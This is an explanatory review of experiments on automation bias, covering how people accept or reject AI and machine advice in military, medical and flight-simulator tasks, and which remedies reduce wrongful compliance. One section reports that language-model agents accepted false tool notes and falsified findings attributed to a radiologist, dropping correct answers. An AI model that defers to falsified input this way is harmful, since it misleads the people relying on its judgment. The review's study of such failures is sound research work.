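A person deciding whether to ignore the machine should consider the quality of past warnings, the strength of other evidence and the consequences of each mistake. The decision shouldn't depend on whether they made a choice before or after seeing the advice, or on the number of clicks.

People also give too little weight to an aid's quality. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Wiczorek and colleagues' students made the opposite mistake and underused cues that were right at least nine times in ten. Adjusting too little to an aid's quality could explain both results,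 because it would lead people to obey poor aids too often and ignore good ones too often, even if they had no special deference to machines or dislike of them.

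## What do experiments with recent AI advice show?

In most experiments on AI advice since 2024, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Researchers can therefore count how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one, which measures commission errors more directly than the older simulators did. They usually can't count omission errors, because the AI always gives an answer.

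In most of these tasks, giving one answer is as much an action as giving another, as when people choose between two diagnoses. The passive choice is to keep one's first answer, so omission bias would make people follow the AI too little. Few of the experiments can show whether people find advice to act harder to ignore than advice not to act.

### Telling friend from enemy

Kahn and colleagues gave people seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did not have to fire at the aircraft, so following the advice meant only changing an answer. The experiment could measure commission errors but not omission errors, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise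 their answers.

The participants were 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, and 702 members of the public, surveyed in 2022. The public group came from nine countries, including the United States, and everyone in it was 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%.

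These percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. They are 143 of 1,592 cases for the public and 20 of 516 for the cadets. Each person had five easier rounds, with a four in nine chance of AI advice in each, so the 702 members of the public should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9). That is close to 1,592, so the percentages probably cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts that the public would switch in 18.2% of cases and the cadets in 8.3%.

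Even these figures include people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, so they had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the cadets 77%. If each group's first answers were as accurate in the later rounds as in practice, the public changed about 35% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 11%.

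The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the total includes every round with AI advice, people who had no reason to switch because they were right from the start count as having rejected the advice.

The cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may be the reason, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took part three years later, when people had seen many more AI mistakes.

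The experiment gives no sign that people defer more to machines than to humans. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was significant. The cadets responded more to the adviser's preparation than to whether it was an AI or a human. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when the testing and training were still in progress.

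### Advice to use force and advice to hold back

A simulation of drone strikes comes closer to comparing advice to act with advice to refrain. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

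The robot told participants that it could be wrong. It contradicted them in half the trials, whether or not they were right. Participants changed their identification after 58.3% of contradictions in the laboratory and 67.3% online, but almost never when the robot agreed with them. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online. After a contradiction, their final answers were right only 53.8% and 41.3% of the time.

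Participants changed their minds more readily when they had first identified an enemy than an ally. A robot that contradicted "enemy" was in effect advising restraint, so advice to hold back moved people more than advice to use force. Holbrook and colleagues do not give separate percentages. If their models use the usual log-odds scale, the odds of changing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "ally" in both experiments, and the odds of a final decision against the first identification were 2.1 and 2.3 times as high. Some of this larger effect may come from a reluctance to fire unrelated to the robot.

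Omission bias predicts this pattern, and a general preference for action predicts the opposite. Participants were told that enemies left alive would also kill civilians, which was meant to make the two mistakes equally bad. But they may still have thought it worse to kill a child themselves than to fail to stop someone else from killing one. Skitka's students leaned towards action when the action was shutting down a reactor. People in both studies may have been choosing the mistake they found easier to accept, whether or not it required action.

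The participants' beliefs make their frequent changes of mind more reasonable. Those who gave in had been less sure of their first answers, with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who held firm. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone with those beliefs should usually follow the robot, so their mistake was believing that it was competent.

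They could hardly have found this out during the experiment, since nobody told them which answers were right. The rate of disagreement was only a weak clue. If a person is right 70% of the time and a robot 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of trials. That is between seven and eight agreements in 12 trials, and few people would notice that the robot agreed only six times. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people trusted the robot because it was a machine.

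Military participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas, were more sceptical in their written comments. Several doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. Such comments are weak evidence of what people do, because the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert also wrote that an alert alone was not enough reason to do so.

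### Doctors and language models

Language models make physicians more accurate on average, but also lead them to abandon some right answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians before and after they saw a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 64.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%), so physicians made a commission error in roughly one such case in three.

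The physicians' response depended heavily on whether the model's answer came with a citation that supported it.

| Situation | Physician's response | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | Adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong | Gave up the right answer | 8% | 65% |

Citations made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice, especially bad advice. The gap in acceptance between good and bad advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12, so physicians were worse at telling them apart when the advice had a citation. Some extra trust would be reasonable if answers with citations are more often right. But a citation can also make people feel that someone has already checked the answer, which is another way automation bias can arise.

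A commission error is easiest to identify when the doctor has committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Otherwise, an experimenter needs to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake alone, which Skitka could not measure in her simulator. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctor saw the suggestions in some consultations, while in others the AI produced them without displaying them.

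When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. About 70% of the apparent compliance would therefore have occurred anyway. One reason is that the AI's information depended on what the doctor chose to ask, so a doctor pursuing a wrong diagnosis could lead the AI to suggest it too. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in such errors to a large increase. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%.

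A baseline of decisions made without advice matters most when the decision is hard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 228 physicians, those without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of their decisions. Across the group, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. A physician who agrees with poor advice on such a case might have chosen the same treatment without it.

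According to NEJM Clinician, the trial planned in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gave 44 physicians six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Diagnostic scores were significantly lower in the group with the flawed suggestions, so the course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the benefit of good advice.

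*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's suggestions, while specialists did not improve. Misleading suggestions greatly reduced the less experienced doctors' gain, but this does not by itself show that they did worse than without help.

These trials varied how good the advice was or how doctors received it, but not whether it recommended treatment or waiting. So they can't show whether doctors find it harder to ignore a recommendation to act than one to wait.

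### Wrong estimates under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images in each session. Following the AI meant moving a number up or down, so the task had no passive option and could not detect omission errors. It could detect cases where a wrong AI estimate replaced a good human one.

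The rate of such replacements was about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in earlier medical studies. Some may have been ordinary inconsistency, because experts who estimate the same image twice do not always give the same answer. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI.

Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. The experts' final estimates were further from the truth because they leaned more on the AI when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues describe a common measure of this leaning, the weight of advice:

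weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. Earlier research found an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more.

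The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. But a weight near 0.5 is about right when two independent estimates are equally accurate. In the example, if the true figure is 40%, the AI has misled the expert by 10 points, but averaging may still be the best policy over many images. Hurrying also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, which is a good reason to give the AI more weight when time is short. To demonstrate a bias, the researchers would have to show that the experts gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified.

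### When disagreeing takes more work

McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes a fixed penalty for any disagreement with an aid, even a justified one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Bias in the Loop* by making disagreement more work. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Half of the participants also had to enter the correct figure if they said the one shown was wrong.

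Participants saw the AI's figure before giving any answer of their own, and they could accept it with a single click. The experiment could detect commission errors, in which people accepted a wrong figure, and cases where they rejected a correct one. It could not detect omission errors because the AI always supplied a figure.

People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more of its errors but also made fewer needless corrections. This may be because the requirement acted as a penalty for disagreement, or because people who looked for the right figure discovered that the AI's figure was already correct.

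The extra work did not make people less accurate overall, although Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the participants. Of the seven figures that counted towards the results, four were wrong and three were right, so for accuracy to rise, the rate of needless corrections must have fallen by more than 4/3 of the increase in the rate of missed errors. With a more reliable AI, most corrections would be needless, so a little extra work might improve accuracy more.

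The high error rate also helps explain why people who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly by missing fewer errors. Scepticism helps when more than half of the figures are wrong, but with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the harm from sceptics' needless corrections could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

Two other changes made no detectable difference. Participants first saw three figures that were either all right or all wrong, but this did not affect how they treated the seven that counted. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts less checking after a run of good advice, but three figures may be too few, and nobody told participants whether the figures were right. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either, though at £0.75 it may have been too small.

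The type of error the AI made mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. They had the evidence in front of them each time. Many probably accepted the last kind of error because they didn't recognise it, rather than because they were reluctant to contradict an AI.

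### Are experts less susceptible?

Most participants in such experiments are not experts and have no stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this exaggerates automation bias. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Most of the other six used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have little reason to check the advice.

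This pattern is useful, but the survey can't establish its cause. Ziadeh and Knoche did not combine effect sizes, and their groups of studies with automation bias add up to ten rather than nine. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict uncertain events, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which makes the advice hard to check. Experts may do better because they are more motivated, know more, or were given advice that was easier to check.

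*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues showing that even experts doing a realistic task can be highly susceptible to wrong AI advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings they were shown were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
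|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Part of each difference may arise because the right ratings helped the radiologists, not because the wrong ones misled them, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Even so, the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong, although bad advice influenced them less than it did the less experienced radiologists. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

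Ziadeh and Knoche are therefore probably right that results from online workers overstate how often experts would follow bad advice. Their explanation, that online workers lack incentive, has less support. Differences in knowledge explain the radiologists' results more easily, because all the radiologists were doing their own job and the most experienced were best able to see that a rating was wrong.

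### AI agents as users of automated aids

AI agents that use automated tools can make the same errors as people, though not always in the same direction. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven language model configurations look for security flaws in code, with notes from an analysis program. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, whereas false notes that one was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models usually responded to a false alarm by looking for the missing check and finding it, but they often repeated a false assurance without looking. Skitka's students did the reverse in the nuclear scenario, tending to follow the computer's alarm and override its all-clear. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) measured how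 often a false finding made four models abandon a correct answer about a medical image. The rate ranged from 7.7% to 83.3% when the finding came from an analysis tool, and from 76.9% to 88.9% when it came in a message attributed to a radiologist. People in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, responded about equally to human and AI advice. The models may have responded differently to the two sources because of the message's format rather than the mention of a radiologist, and Roy and colleagues' pilot study used only 20 images.

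## What reduces wrongful compliance, and at what cost?

If people distrusted the aid, they would follow its wrong advice less often, but they would also reject more of its correct advice. A better remedy would help them tell correct advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites this goal. To judge a remedy, researchers have to measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they follow correct advice. If the aid can also be silent, they have to measure omission errors too.

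Suppose a fraction q of an aid's advice is wrong, and a remedy lowers the share of wrong advice that people follow by x percentage points and the share of correct advice by y. If all mistakes are equally bad, and everyone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer, the remedy reduces mistakes only when

qx > (1 − q)y.

Few directives were wrong in Skitka's first simulator experiment, so to avoid increasing total errors, a remedy would have had to cut wrongful compliance by nearly 15 percentage points for every point by which it reduced rightful compliance.

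In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and its advice appeared in one of four displays. With the first display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With the last, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. They were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad, but they made more correct decisions (66.9% compared with 61.7%) because most of the advice was right. Switching from the last display back to the first would therefore cut wrongful compliance by 8 points but make people's decisions worse.

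### Training, orders and a second person

Skitka tested several remedies at once with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four simulated flights with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. As before, the students knew that the map and gauges were always right. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

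The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | What the students learned | Wrong directives obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the instruments | 3.84 (64%) |
| Verification | They must check every directive | 3.31 (55%) |
| Automation bias | People tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids, and how to avoid them; they must check every directive | 2.59 (43%) |

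Only the training affected commission errors, which averaged 3.25 across all crews, and nothing affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick draw the same conclusion in the published article.

The evidence for the training is weaker than reported. Skitka gives an F ratio of 12.80 for its effect on commission errors, but her averages and standard deviations imply a ratio of only about 3.8, which is still statistically significant. She also reports that the automation bias group did better than both other groups, but on these figures only its advantage over the normal training group is reliable. Its difference from the group that was only told to check (2.59 versus 3.31) could be due to chance, so learning about the errors may have added little to the order to check.

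The training included an instruction to watch the instruments even when the aid was silent, but students who received it missed as many unannounced events as the others. When the aid gives a directive, people know when to check, but to catch an event it misses, they have to keep looking at the gauges while they work the joystick. The attentional model predicts that this monitoring will suffer when another task competes for attention, and knowing about the problem doesn't remove the other task.

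The "Verify" prompt appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check. It might have worked on people who had forgotten they could check, but it could not make checking easier.

More surprisingly, Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and single students. Two people checking independently, each with this experiment's average 54% chance of missing a contradiction, would obey only 29% of wrong directives if either could stop the other. The co-pilots were therefore not acting as independent checks. The multiplication task may have distracted them, or each person may have left the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. A parallel simulation with two-person crews of professional pilots also produced both kinds of error, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

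Skitka does not report how often each group followed the correct directives, so students who had learned about automation bias may have checked more or simply obeyed less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions "cannot" prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since even her best-trained group obeyed more than two of the six wrong directives.

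### Practice with a failing aid

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can. Bahner and colleagues gave half of their students a practice session in which the aid failed to announce two of ten faults. The other half practised with a perfect aid and were told only that it could fail.

When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures during practice. The experienced students had also been opening more readings between alarms, about 19 a minute compared with 14. The difference in missed faults had almost disappeared by the second fault the aid missed, which only 22.2% of the students who had started without that experience also missed. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the others learned in practice. Each group had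 only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

This practice did not reduce commission errors. The two groups checked the aid's diagnoses about equally, and similar shares of each followed the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that people need to catch.

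In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, half of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. In the longer sessions, an early failure raised the share of necessary readings that students opened from 92.0% to 97.4%, without significantly increasing the time they took.

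After the early failure, the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even as it did. This suggests that the failure changed how they worked as well as making them suspicious. They may also have rejected more of the correct diagnoses.

Practice with an aid that sometimes fails mainly addresses incomplete checking. One drawback is that trainers have to stage failures, and an aid that misses two faults in ten during practice may seem much less reliable than it is. People who expect that rate in real use could waste effort checking an aid that rarely fails.

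### Accountability

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether students in the flight simulator would make fewer errors if they had to answer for their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable, perhaps because pilots may already feel responsible for their decisions.

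Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe parallel studies of students and pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though feeling accountable may not have been the cause.

What people are held accountable for also matters. If accountability makes needless actions and misses both twice as bad, the action threshold stays the same, but following wrong advice becomes twice as bad, so more checks are worth the effort. If supervisors investigate only misses, only misses become worse. In the cockpit example, making a miss twice as bad lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.11, so a pilot will obey more false alarms. Accountability for accuracy can therefore reduce wrongful compliance, while fear of blame for ignoring a warning can increase it. Withholding uncertain recommendations,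 as McLaughlin and Spiess propose, would relieve that fear without changing how supervisors judge mistakes.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The accountable students may have checked the aid more carefully or followed it less. Following an aid less does little harm when it is wrong 40% of the time, so the result may not carry over to a highly accurate one.

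### Answering before the advice appears

"Cognitive forcing functions" are designs that make people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. In one design, participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

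The AI was right about 75% of the time. The table shows how the 199 participants did at finding the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced wrongful compliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with immediate advice. If the AI was wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people given correct advice found the right ingredient about 67% of the time under the forcing designs, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. On these rough figures, the forcing designs would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong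 more than about a fifth of the time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that such designs reduce reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and lower performance.

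Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in their main analysis and found no significant differences between them, so their results can't show that answering first, in particular, helps. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on request separately. In the test, 80 people were asked whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When people had to request the advice, they requested it for only 26.5% of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw it. They also followed advice more readily when they had requested it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

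Answering first does not prevent commission errors either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before they saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost 9.6 points when it was wrong. The benefit still outweighs the harm unless the AI is wrong more than half the time. The study compared having feedback with having none, so it doesn't show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the feedback first.

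*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging study, in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. If a forcing design works by making people think, it will do little for those who wait out the delay or make the extra click without thinking harder.

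### Advice only after a contradiction

In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed people the AI's advice only if it contradicted their first answer. Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs of faces this way, 40 with the advice visible from the start, and 40 without advice.

People were sceptical when the AI contradicted them, but more so when it was wrong. They kept a correct answer 83.85% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and kept a wrong answer 40.83% of the time when correct advice contradicted it. Some scepticism was reasonable, because the AI was right in only about 64% of contradictions, even though it was right 92.5% of the time overall. Most of its correct answers agreed with what people already thought. The participants would have got 7.5% of their final answers wrong if they had accepted every contradiction, and 11.7% if they had rejected every one. Their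 actual error rate was 6.8%, so they did better than they would have by following either rule.

It is harder to say whether this design was better than showing the advice immediately. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all decisions.

| Mistake | Advice shown immediately | Advice only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer although the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
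| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

When the AI was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it more often under the new design (2.82%, up from 2.12%). They accepted wrong advice less often (0.90%), but that figure leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI and so received no advice. Kokje and colleagues found that the new design did better if they excluded these shared mistakes, but doing so removes many of the hardest pairs from the new design's results only. The design's advantage came from cases where the AI was right, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

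The same faces tended to be difficult for both people and the AI. People's first answers were wrong for 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, but for 10.6% of the others. Showing the AI's answer only when it contradicts the person's first answer protects their independent judgement, but it can't catch mistakes that the person and the AI share. People who know how the system works may also take the absence of an AI answer as confirmation.

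Adding a second AI creates a similar problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams adopted it 82% of the time, but when the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams switched 45% of the time. Teams abandoned a correct first answer in 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% of cases where both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

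### Making checks easier

Most of the remedies above push people to check despite the effort, but designers can also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that is as hard to follow as the problem is to solve gives people no new reason to check, and it may make wrong advice more persuasive, as the citations did for physicians.

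Asking people questions may help those who look at the evidence without taking it in. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first worked with only an AI's suggestions and then with an additional aid. When that aid was a set of questions to reflect on, they became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones. Practice could have contributed, because the questions always came in the later phase, but people who received visual explanations in that phase improved only slightly. Of the remedies discussed here, asking questions comes closest to improving people's ability to tell good advice from bad, although the questions take time to answer.

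A cockpit designer could display the engine's gauge reading next to the fire warning, so that pilots could check the warning at a glance. A pilot who would otherwise skip the check might then catch a false alarm. The new display would not help a pilot who reads the gauge correctly but is afraid to override the computer.
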